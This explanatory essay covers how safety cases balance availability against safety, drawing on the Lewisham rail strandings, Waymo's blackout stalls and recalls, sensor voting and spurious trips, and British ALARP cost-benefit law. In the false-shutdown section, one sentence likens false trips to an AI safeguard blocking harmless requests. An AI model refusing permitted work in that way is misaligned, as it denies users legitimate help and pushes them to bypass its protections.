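According to *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), a passenger climbed down from a Southeastern train near Lewisham station at about 18:41. Trains could still run on the neighbouring lines, and the third rail, which supplies the trains with electricity, was live. The train had stood at a signal for more than an hour because the one in front was having trouble drawing power through ice. *Learning the lessons from Lewisham winter incident*, by the passenger watchdog Transport Focus, counts nine stranded trains carrying several thousand people. Most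 of the trains were stuck for over four hours, and many passengers let themselves out onto the track.

Simon French, the chief inspector of RAIB, described a crowded commuter train with little information and no toilets. Staff who expect a train to move within minutes tend to put off deciding on a rescue, and at Lewisham passengers left the train before staff acted. Once people are on the track, controllers have to stop other trains and cut the current, which lengthens the wait and gives more passengers a reason to climb out.

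Five minutes after the train stopped working, this had caused no harm that a railway safety case covers, but after an hour it had exposed people to electrocution and to being hit by passing trains, which are railway accidents by any definition. The danger arose only because passengers chose to leave, but a dutyholder that assumes people will sit quietly for four hours without a toilet has made a poor prediction, and that assumption needs evidence like any other. The railway had recent evidence against it. In November 2017, passengers climbed down from a stranded train close to a live rail at Peckham Rye, a few kilometres away.

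The claim "a train stopped at a signal is safe" therefore needs a time limit. To support the claim, a dutyholder might show that it can bring a stranded train to a platform, or evacuate it under supervision, before conditions on board lead passengers to get off by themselves. The limit would be shorter for a packed train without toilets than for a half-empty one with heating and a buffet. The safety case has to cover the availability of some way to get people off the train, including the equipment that keeps ice off the third rail and the staff who can reach the train, but it does not have to show that trains will run on time.

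### Driverless cars and the San Francisco blackout

For a driverless car, the nearest thing to a safe state is the minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the widely used levels of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car stops, so it may stop in its own lane, pull out of traffic, or drive itself back to the depot. The word "minimal" can mislead, because a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may have reached its minimal risk condition and still be in serious danger.

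On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis halted at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking (Fortune, 2025). Some of these stopped in the middle of a junction, and drivers swerved around them.

Three days later, Waymo published an explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns crossing, but a car sometimes requests remote confirmation before it goes. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

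Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars send twelve. The queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait 12 minutes for an answer. If the cars sent nine requests a minute, the same staff would keep up. Each car behaves as its designers intended in both cases, and the delay comes from the limited capacity of the staff they share.

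Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests that the basic method worked most of the time. The company didn't say how many cars stalled, so the failure rate can't be calculated. If one crossing in a hundred had gone wrong, about 70 junctions would have been blocked. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some driverless taxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another. The commentary expresses doubt that a company can manage this if it treats each car as independent.

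Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves, partly to keep the streets clear for emergency vehicles. A car stalled in a junction can delay an ambulance or cause a collision, so the ability to finish crossing a junction and park passes the test for inclusion in the safety case. The ability to sell rides does not, since Waymo gave that up for the evening without endangering anyone. As a remedy, the company began sending its cars information about regional outages so they would cross dark junctions "more decisively".

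### The opposite error

A car can also fail by moving when it should stay still. Ten days before the blackout, Waymo had filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles for passing stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, explains that the cars were designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hurt. The corrected software no longer gives getting out of the way priority over staying stopped for the bus.

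This fault is in a sense the reverse of the one in the blackout. A rule meant to keep the car from blocking others caused it to pass a vehicle that children might have been boarding.

In May 2026 seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction, after six similar events in Phoenix in April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the cars either failed to recognise the construction zones or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company kept its cars off freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June. Another recall that spring, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

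The freeway fix did not last. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the freeway service an "imminent hazard" to the public and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway trips elsewhere too. Before lifting the order, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

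On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. For the one concerning closed freeway lanes, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Waymo had no final remedy by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways. It narrowed the scope of permitted use because it could not yet support the wider claim.

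The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the person who gave it. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

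The evidence does not support the conclusion that Waymo caused its freeway problems by making its cars bolder after the blackout. The school bus fault appeared three months before the blackout, and the July filing covers software going back to March 2022. Neither that filing nor the press accounts of the November recalls mention the blackout update as a cause.

In each of these events, the car had to decide whether to move or stop. A driverless car that is readier to move will block fewer junctions, but it will also enter more places where it should not be unless it gets better at recognising its surroundings. Better recognition can reduce both errors, and the blackout update partly provided it by telling the cars that the power was out. Even so, a fix may not work. Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into the school bus remedy, because most of the violations it is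 examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. A safety case that treats each fault as closed once the new software is installed would have been wrong about both the school buses and the construction zones.

### What the UN and British rules require about stopping

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while a driver remains available. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, normally for at least ten seconds, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a halt, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h, the highest speed the original version allowed, takes about four seconds and 35 metres. Amendments later raised the limit to 130 km/h. Stopping from that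 speed takes about nine seconds and 163 metres, and the traffic behind may be moving just as fast. The manufacturer has to satisfy the approval authority that the system, including this manoeuvre, poses no unreasonable risk to the people in the car or to other road users.

In January 2026, a working party agreed the text of a broader UN regulation that also covers vehicles with no driver to fall back on. The regulation makes a safety case a formal part of approval. The manufacturer must show that the system detects when it cannot continue and can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. The system must also adapt to surrounding traffic, for instance by not disrupting the flow, so the safety requirements include a limited form of availability.

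In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally, at least to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. If the vehicle can ask a person to take over, it must give them enough time to do so and deal safely with the situation if they fail to respond. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations and a statement of safety principles. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report the Act largely follows, recommended that developers submit a safety case to obtain authorisation. The government's code of practice for trials already calls for one.

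These requirements deal mostly with one vehicle at a time, but a stop that is acceptable for one car may not be acceptable for two hundred. The British Act partly addresses this by making a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey when nobody on board is in charge. To show that it can do so, an operator would need evidence of how its remote staff would perform on the worst day it can reasonably foresee, with the power out across a third of the city and most of its cars requesting help. Average response times would not be enough, since those from an ordinary Saturday could not have been used to predict performance on the evening of 20 December.

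## How shutdown systems trade missed dangers against false shutdowns

If a plant has a safe state, engineers can install a protection system that puts the plant into that state automatically. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipe whose pressure must not exceed 48 bar. Sensors measure the pressure, and a controller closes two shutdown valves when it reaches the limit.

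This system can fail in two ways. In a dangerous failure, the pressure reaches 48 bar and the valves stay open. In a false shutdown, the valves close while the pressure is normal. Everyone notices a false shutdown because the flow stops. The fault behind a dangerous failure can stay hidden for months, since a sensor stuck at 40 bar gives the same reading as a working sensor on a pipe holding steady at 40 bar.

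Many simple design changes make one of these failures rarer and the other more common. If the engineers lower the trip point to 45 bar, the valves have more time to close, but an ordinary swing in pressure may now stop the plant. Adding the second valve means that one can jam in an emergency and the other will still stop the flow, but either valve can also stop the flow by closing for no reason. Fail-safe wiring turns a broken cable from a hidden fault into a false shutdown, as in railway signalling. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes this as a side effect of fail-safe design.

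ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for nuclear inspectors, says that a system with only safe faults is likely to be acceptable for safety, though the dutyholder may reject it because of its low availability.

### Voting between sensors

Engineers can install several sensors and choose how many must signal danger before the plant shuts down, an arrangement called voting. In a one-out-of-two system, a signal from either sensor shuts the plant down. A two-out-of-two system requires signals from both sensors, and a two-out-of-three system requires signals from any two.

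Suppose each sensor has hidden dangerous failures at a rate of *a* per year, and technicians test it every *t* years. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so a failed sensor is out of action for half the interval on average. A single sensor is therefore out of action for a fraction *at*/2 of the time. This fraction is its probability of failing on demand, the chance that it does not respond in a real emergency.

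A one-out-of-two system misses the emergency only if both sensors have failed. At time *x* after the last test, the probability of that is about (*ax*)², where *a* is each sensor's failure rate. Over a test interval of length *t*, this averages (*at*)²/3. A two-out-of-two system misses the emergency if either sensor has failed, so its average probability is about *at*, twice that of a single sensor. A two-out-of-three system misses it if any two sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so the average probability is about 3 × (*at*)²/3, or (*at*)². Lundteigen and Rausand derive these approximations in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, assuming that the sensors are identical, fail independently at a constant rate and are tested at the same time. The approximations also require *at* to be small.

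False shutdowns depend on the repair time instead of the test interval, because a false signal is noticed when it occurs. Suppose each sensor gives s false signals a year and a repair takes r years. One sensor causes s false shutdowns a year, and a one-out-of-two system causes 2s. A two-out-of-two system stops the plant only if one sensor gives a false signal while the other is awaiting repair. The first false signal occurs at a rate of 2s a year, and the chance that the other sensor gives one within the repair time is sr, so the system causes 2s²r false shutdowns a year. In a two-out-of-three system, the first false signal occurs at a rate of 3s a year and either of the other two sensors can give the second, so the rate is 3s × 2sr, or 6s²r.

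The table uses a = 0.02 per year, t = 1 year, s = 0.1 per year and r = 8 hours (8/8,760 of a year).

| Voting | Probability of failing on demand | In the example | False shutdowns a year | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | at/2 | 0.01 (1 in 100) | s | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
| One out of two | (at)²/3 | 0.00013 (1 in 7,500) | 2s | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| Two out of two | at | 0.02 (1 in 50) | 2s²r | 0.000018 (one in 55,000 years) |
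| Two out of three | (at)² | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) | 6s²r | 0.000055 (one in 18,000 years) |

With two sensors, the dutyholder has to choose which failure to reduce. One-out-of-two voting misses one seventy-fifth as many emergencies as a single sensor but doubles the false shutdowns. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates false shutdowns but misses twice as many emergencies as a single sensor. Adding a third sensor reduces both missed emergencies and false shutdowns.

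The example also shows why ONR warns inspectors about a rule of thumb that some nuclear dutyholders use. The rule counts a system as fail-safe if at least 90 per cent of its failures are safe. The single sensor falls short, at 83 per cent. It would pass if its false signals rose from 0.1 to 0.18 a year, even though it would miss just as many emergencies.

### Faults that strike every sensor at once

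Nobody should believe a prediction of one false shutdown in 18,000 years. The formulas assume that the sensors fail independently, but a technician may calibrate all three with the same faulty instrument, or a cold night may freeze all three. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they usually model it by assuming that a fixed share of all failures, b, strikes every sensor together. The shared part behaves like one extra sensor that can defeat the whole group. For two out of three, the formulas become:

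probability of failing on demand ≈ ((1 − b)at)² + bat/2

false shutdowns a year ≈ 6((1 − b)s)²r + bs

If 10 per cent of failures strike all the sensors at once, the example changes as follows.

| Voting | Probability of failing on demand | False shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
| One out of two | 0.0011 (1 in 900) | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| Two out of two | 0.02 (1 in 50) | 0.01 (one in 100 years) |
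| Two out of three | 0.0013 (1 in 750) | 0.01 (one in 100 years) |

The table follows Ye in not adjusting two figures for shared faults. When either sensor alone can cause the failure, a fault shared by both counts once instead of twice. The exact values are therefore 0.19 false shutdowns a year for a one-out-of-two system, and a 0.019 probability of failing on demand for a two-out-of-two system.

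Redundancy still helps, but far less. A single sensor now misses 9 times as many emergencies as one-out-of-two voting, down from 75 times, and about 7.5 times as many as two-out-of-three voting, down from 25 times. It causes 10 times as many false shutdowns as two-out-of-three voting, down from about 1,800 times. Shared faults cause three quarters of the emergencies that the two-out-of-three system still misses. In Lundteigen and Rausand's worked example, where sensors fail less often, the proportion is about 87 per cent.

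Ten per cent is below the range that one review of field data proposed. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed common-cause shares from 11 per cent for pressure safety valves to 20 per cent for fire dampers, where a 2013 industry handbook had used 5 to 7 per cent. For the transmitters that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, they raised the share from 6 to 15 per cent. The transmitter estimate is based on fairly few failures. Among 1,746 transmitters there were 112 hidden dangerous failures, of which 32 belonged to common-cause events. Results also varied a lot between installations, and some had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment.

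These figures cover only dangerous failures. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the share for false signals may differ because the causes differ. For instance, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close early. The table therefore simplifies by using 10 per cent for both.

Voting also doesn't prevent a false shutdown when working sensors all respond to something other than the hazard they are meant to detect. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a flame detector that responds to welding. Three working detectors may all respond to the welder's flame, and the voting system will then shut the plant down.

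Adding more identical sensors soon brings little benefit. A fourth sensor, with two out of four needed for a shutdown, only lowers the probability of failing on demand from 0.0013 to 0.0010, because the shared faults remain. Under ONR's guide, a dutyholder generally cannot claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for a system built from identical equipment, however many copies it installs. To claim a lower failure rate, the dutyholder normally needs diversity, such as a second system that measures temperature instead of pressure and is designed by a different team.

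### Why two out of three is so common

Suppose a company wants its sensors to miss no more than 2 emergencies in 1,000 and cause no more than one false shutdown in 50 years. With common-cause failures included, a single sensor meets neither limit. One out of two fails only the limit on false shutdowns, and two out of two fails only the limit on missed emergencies. Two out of three meets both limits but needs a third sensor. It catches slightly fewer emergencies than one out of two but causes about one-twentieth as many false shutdowns.

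A third sensor also shows the operators which reading to suspect while the plant is running, just as two of the three computers can outvote a faulty one.

If the operators force the suspect sensor's output to "no danger", the other two must both respond before the plant shuts down. The system becomes two out of two, the worst arrangement in the table for catching emergencies, and ONR says dutyholders should not use a bypass that has this effect. If the operators force the output to "danger", either of the remaining sensors can shut the plant down, so the system catches emergencies well but a single false signal stops production. A fourth sensor avoids this problem, because a two-out-of-four system with one sensor bypassed becomes two out of three.

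Long repairs can add far more to a shutdown system's probability of failing on demand than hidden failures do. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for a one-out-of-two system that takes a month to repair, as a subsea system might. Hidden failures contribute 0.000026 to the probability. Keeping the plant running with the whole protection system disconnected during repairs adds 0.00146, which is 57 times as much. Disconnecting only the faulty part adds 0.000037, and stopping the plant adds nothing. This choice largely trades production against safety, and the dutyholder makes it after the sensors are installed.

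More frequent testing can sometimes avoid the trade-off. If technicians test the two-out-of-three system every six months instead of every year, its probability of failing on demand falls from 0.0013 to about 0.0006, and the rate of false signals doesn't change. But the test itself must not cause a shutdown. ONR gives a spurious reactor trip as an example of what testing during operation should avoid.

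### The two targets in IEC 61511

IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) is the current first part of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection systems in process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Under the standard, the user writes a specification for each protective function. The specification includes separate targets for dangerous failures and false shutdowns, as well as the function's safe state, response time, test intervals and bypass rules.

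The target for dangerous failures is a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only in rare emergencies, each level is a range for the probability that the function fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failing on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Users work out the level they need from the risk. If the pressure in a pipe would exceed the pipe's limit once in ten years, and the company can tolerate a burst once in 2,000 years, the protection may fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed. That probability, 0.005, falls in level 2. Users rarely need level 4, and the standard favours redesigning the process to avoid it.

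The assumed share of common-cause failures can decide which level a design reaches. With the older figure of 6 per cent, the two-out-of-three sensors in the example have a probability of failing on demand of 0.00095, just inside the range for level 3. With the 15 per cent that Hauge and colleagues propose, the same sensors have a probability of 0.0018, which is only level 2.

For false shutdowns, the user has to state a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each function. The standard has no scale of levels for this rate. A company that loses a lot of money in every outage may allow one false shutdown in 50 years, while a company with a batch process that restarts in ten minutes may accept one a year. Ye says that the standard also has no formulas for calculating the rate, and that safety engineers often overlook the requirement because they are preoccupied with the integrity level.

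The safety specification thus includes the need to keep production running, as a target for false shutdowns that a reviewer can see. Meeting that target does not excuse a design that misses its integrity level, so the company cannot justify two-out-of-two voting just because it rarely interrupts production. It has to find a design that meets both targets or relax the false shutdown target.

Both targets apply to the whole function, including the controller and the valves. If each of the two valves in Ye's example closed by mistake once every 20 years, the pair would cause one false shutdown every ten years. That is ten times as many as the two-out-of-three sensors cause, so buying better sensors would do little to reduce false shutdowns.

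Engineers disagree on how to classify a false shutdown. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, counts it as a safe failure. OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry, counts it as a critical one because of its effect on production, as Lundteigen and Rausand note. The word "safe" is accurate as long as the shutdown leaves the plant in a safe state and nothing dangerous happens during the shutdown or restart.

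### How false shutdowns cause harm

Sometimes the protective action is itself dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates during normal driving, and a valve that closes by mistake on the outlet of an oil and gas separator. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, are a much worse example and killed 346 people. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and in both crashes the reading was false. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. This is in effect two-out-of-two voting, which is sensible when acting wrongly is more dangerous than failing to act.

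In most process plants, the shutdown itself is fairly harmless and the danger comes afterwards. Stopping and restarting puts stress on equipment, and operators must carry out many manual steps they rarely practise. ONR describes restarting as "a more dangerous operational mode" and adds that operators may feel pressure to restore the plant before the fault is fully resolved. In March 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery while operators were starting up a unit. The accident illustrates the danger of starting up, although this start-up followed planned maintenance rather than a false shutdown.

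Restarting after a false shutdown can cause an accident, and the sensor example shows how likely that must be to change which voting scheme is safer. Suppose real emergencies occur once in ten years. With common-cause failures included, two-out-of-three voting misses about one more emergency in 46,000 years than one-out-of-two voting, but it avoids 19 false shutdowns a century. If more than about one restart in 9,000 causes an accident as serious as a missed emergency, two-out-of-three voting is the safer design, regardless of what outages cost.

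The same calculation gives much less support to two-out-of-two voting. Over 1,000 years, it misses one more emergency than a single sensor and avoids 90 false shutdowns. It would be safer only if more than about one restart in 90 ended in such an accident, and few companies would run a plant that dangerous. A dutyholder who prefers two-out-of-two voting for an ordinary shutdown system is therefore probably protecting production.

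False shutdowns also make operators distrust the system. Ye warns that they may bypass it temporarily or permanently. The workers at the press, for example, might tape over a loose sensor. Users have a similar motive to get round an AI safeguard that blocks harmless requests. Even a short bypass can undo the benefit of redundancy. The one-out-of-two system in the second table fails on demand with a probability of 0.0011. If operators bypass it for four days a year, that probability rises to about 0.012, which is worse than for a single sensor that nobody bypasses.

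False warnings can lead people to disable a warning system, just as false shutdowns can lead them to bypass a shutdown system. On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The air traffic control radar had a function that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over most of the surrounding area because it gave too many false warnings. The crew's errors on the approach were the main cause of the accident, but investigators listed the disabled warning as a contributing cause.

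British nuclear regulation requires dutyholders to take such effects into account. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025) expects them to consider how a safety measure might create new risks, "for example, due to spurious activation". Under ONR's draft principles, dutyholders should also minimise false activation and analyse its effects, assuming that the fault behind it has disabled the system's other safety functions. If a software error opens a reactor's relief valve, for instance, the dutyholder may not rely on the same system to start the emergency cooling.

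A safety case can therefore argue for fewer false shutdowns, provided the argument is about harm to people. Such an argument deserves careful checking because it also favours production. ONR's guides describe how false shutdowns cause harm but give no accident rates, so the dutyholder has to supply them from the plant's own records. In the sensor example, an inspector would want to know how many restarts the plant has had and how many went wrong.

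## Lost production as a cost in the test of reasonable practicability

British safety cases take production into account mainly through the test of reasonable practicability. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same duty as ALARP. What is reasonably practicable depends partly on the cost of the protection, which can include production lost while fitting it. An operator can therefore cite lost output directly when arguing to leave out a safety measure, whereas it has to argue for fewer false shutdowns on the basis of harm to people.

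### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". The accepted meaning comes mostly from a 1949 case about a coal miner named Edwards, who was killed when part of a "travelling road" gave way. Travelling roads are the underground passages that miners use to get to and from their work. Only about half of this one had proper supports, according to *So Far as is Reasonably Practicable*. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and that the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, argued that shoring up every road in every mine would cost too much. But the court had to consider only the road that collapsed.

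Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "in money, time or trouble", that a safety measure involves. The owner may leave the measure out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. HSE quotes both judges in its guidance to inspectors. The case also established that the owner has to make the comparison before the accident, a point Bampton (2025) repeats in training slides.

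Whether the disproportion must be "gross" is open to dispute. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a case about knitting workers' hearing loss, the UK Supreme Court held that the cost must be disproportionate to the risk but need not be grossly so, according to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*. As a result, according to SHP, a trade magazine for safety managers, the standard is proportion in civil claims for compensation and gross disproportion in criminal prosecutions. HSE and ONR still apply gross disproportion, although Nail (2025) reports that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation has recommended a change.

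### What the operator may count

ONR's October 2025 guide lets a dutyholder count any cost it bears itself in putting a measure in place, including equipment, installation, training and lost profit, for instance from a power station outage. But if the station would have shut down anyway, the dutyholder may count only the extra days the measure adds. Counting the whole outage would repeat the Coal Board's mistake of weighing the risk in question against a much larger cost than that of reducing it.

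Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an operator that relies heavily on lost production to argue against a safety measure should show that it could not avoid the loss by doing the work during planned downtime. It may count continuing losses, such as those from a guard that permanently slows a machine, but not the price of a more luxurious design than safety requires. It must also subtract any savings, including the cost of damage to its own plant that the measure is likely to prevent.

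Postponed production counts for much less than lost production. Suppose an oil platform stops for five days, leaving £5 million of oil in the ground. If the operator sells that oil ten years later at the same price, and discounts future money at 3.5 per cent a year, the delay costs about £1.5 million, plus any extra running costs. A power station with a fixed closing date that stops for five days loses five days of electricity for good. If component wear determines when a station closes, the shutdown may only postpone that production.

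The dutyholder's ability to pay does not count in the test. ONR holds rich and poor companies to the same standard, though it accepts that limited means can sometimes affect the "time" or "trouble" a measure involves. Costs that fall on a neighbouring site do not count either, and ONR believes it has no lawful power to weigh national needs such as "keeping the lights on".

The test counts lost profit as a cost but ignores the owner's ability to pay, which has an odd result when electricity prices rise. The owner can better afford to shut the station down, but each lost day counts more heavily against the safety measure. So the law requires somewhat less of a plant in its most profitable years, unless the owner can do the work during a planned outage.

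Lost availability is not always a commercial loss. The Ministry of Defence (2019) counts "loss of defence capability" alongside money in its definition of ALARP. A warship in dock for a safety modification loses no revenue, but it cannot patrol. Since capability has no market price, a reviewer would find that loss harder to check than the cost of a power station's lost production.

### How large a disproportion is "gross"

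Regulators often express the comparison as the cost of a measure divided by the value of the harm it prevents. If the ratio is above a chosen number, the disproportion factor, the dutyholder may reject the measure. A factor of 1 would mean spending up to £1 to prevent £1 of expected harm, and a higher factor favours safety by raising that limit.

No court has set the factor. The figures in ONR's guide come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is higher. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), written for companies that run high-pressure pipelines, recommends 10 unless a company has already established its own value.

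HSE gives two reasons for raising the factor as the risk increases. One is Lord Justice Tucker's remark about cost. The other is that risk estimates are imprecise, and an error does more damage where the risk is high.

### Five extra days of outage

Suppose engineers at a nuclear power station propose a safety measure that would cost £1 million to buy and install and would extend a planned outage from 25 days to 30. Each day of outage costs £0.8 million in lost profit. The measure would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 10,000 for the station's remaining 20 years. Such an accident would cause £1 billion of harm, not counting damage to the station itself.

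cost = £1m + (5 × £0.8m) = £5m

benefit = £1,000m × 1/10,000 × 20 = £2m

The ratio is 2.5, so the operator must fit the measure if the right factor is 10 but not if it is 2. If the operator wrongly counts all 30 days, the cost rises to £25 million and the ratio to 12.5, and it can refuse the measure even at a factor of 10. The table also shows what happens if better planning shortens the extra time.

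| Outage days counted | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | At factor 2 | At factor 3 | At factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the work fits into the 25 days | £1m | 0.5 | Required | Required | Required |
| 3 extra days | £3.4m | 1.7 | Required | Required | Required |
| 5 extra days | £5m | 2.5 | Not required | Required | Required |
| All 30 days (wrong) | £25m | 12.5 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

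Lost production makes up four fifths of the legitimate cost, so the outage schedule matters more than the price of the equipment. If an inspector found a way to shorten the outage by two days, the operator could no longer refuse the measure at factor 2. If higher electricity prices raised the cost of each day to £1.6 million, the five-day outage would bring the ratio to 4.5, and the operator could refuse the measure at factor 3 as well.

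The calculation should also count avoided damage to the station as a saving. If the accident would also destroy £600 million of the operator's own plant, the measure saves the operator an expected £1.2 million over 20 years. The net cost falls to £3.8 million and the ratio to 1.9, just low enough for the measure to be required at a factor of 2.

The example has so far treated harm in 20 years' time as equal to harm today. HSE lets operators discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5 per cent a year, a figure dating from 2003. At that rate the benefit is worth £1.7 million and the ratio of cost to benefit, ignoring damage to the plant, is 2.9. At 3.5 per cent, the minimum rate for future costs, the ratio would be 3.5, so an operator that used the wrong rate could avoid having to take the measure if the factor were 3.

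### Why the calculation cannot stand alone

Neither regulator accepts cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP argument, and ONR does not expect the analysis in most cases. Its inspectors want the dutyholder to explain in words what more it could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do so. The dutyholder can use the ratio of costs to benefits to support its reasons for not doing more.

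The test usually starts from "relevant good practice", meaning the precautions that a regulator recognises as normally sufficient for a given danger. The owner of a power press, for example, cannot leave off the guard by arguing that the lost production would cost more than the injuries. Under HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit calculation can't justify dropping good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. It also can't override a specific legal duty, excuse poor engineering or justify an intolerable risk.

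The test for intolerable risk is separate from ALARP. The upper limits of tolerable risk are the yearly chances of death given earlier for workers and the public. Regulators call a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". These boundaries depend only on the size of the risk, whereas the ALARP duty depends on what the dutyholder could still do to reduce it.

A dutyholder can therefore pass one test and fail the other. An old plant may expose a neighbour to a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the public limit, with no practicable improvement left to make. Its owner has met the ALARP duty, but the risk is unacceptable. A new plant may pose a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, which is broadly acceptable, but if it lacks a £500 valve that would obviously help, its owner has not met the duty. ONR would probably not pursue the valve, since it puts little effort into risks that low, but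 the legal obligation remains.

HSE used to explain the relation differently. Its withdrawn circular on chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, told inspectors that an operator could not demonstrate ALARP for a risk in the intolerable region and had to reduce that risk "almost irrespective of cost".

Under either account, the upper limit can force a plant to close, which the ratio could hardly ever do. The station in the example loses £0.8 million for each idle day, or £292 million a year. Even if the £1 billion accident had a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, closing the station would prevent only £1 million of expected harm a year. The ratio is 292, far above any factor that regulators use. ONR's guide says that a dutyholder whose ageing plant poses an intolerable risk should stop operating it unless there is no safer alternative. ONR's draft principles are more lenient, allowing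 a plant to run above the limit if the dutyholder shows that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to bring the risk down.

HSE also accepts that the purpose of a business can restrict the choice of design. If the business could not exist in any other form, HSE could not reject the design outright and would instead ask how to make it as safe as is reasonably practicable. It expects such cases to be rare, because there are usually several ways of making a product.

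### Arguments for and against the test

The basic argument for weighing cost is that an operator could always spend more on reducing risk, so without some test of cost it could never show that it had done enough. UKOPA points out that a company could put unlimited effort into driving a risk towards zero, and that economic activity would cease if the law required this.

Like other goal-setting rules, the test adapts to new technology. If a new sensor halves the price of detecting gas, a measure that was once too expensive may become compulsory without any change in the law. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls this flexibility "a great advantage" but acknowledges that it requires both regulator and dutyholder to make difficult judgements.

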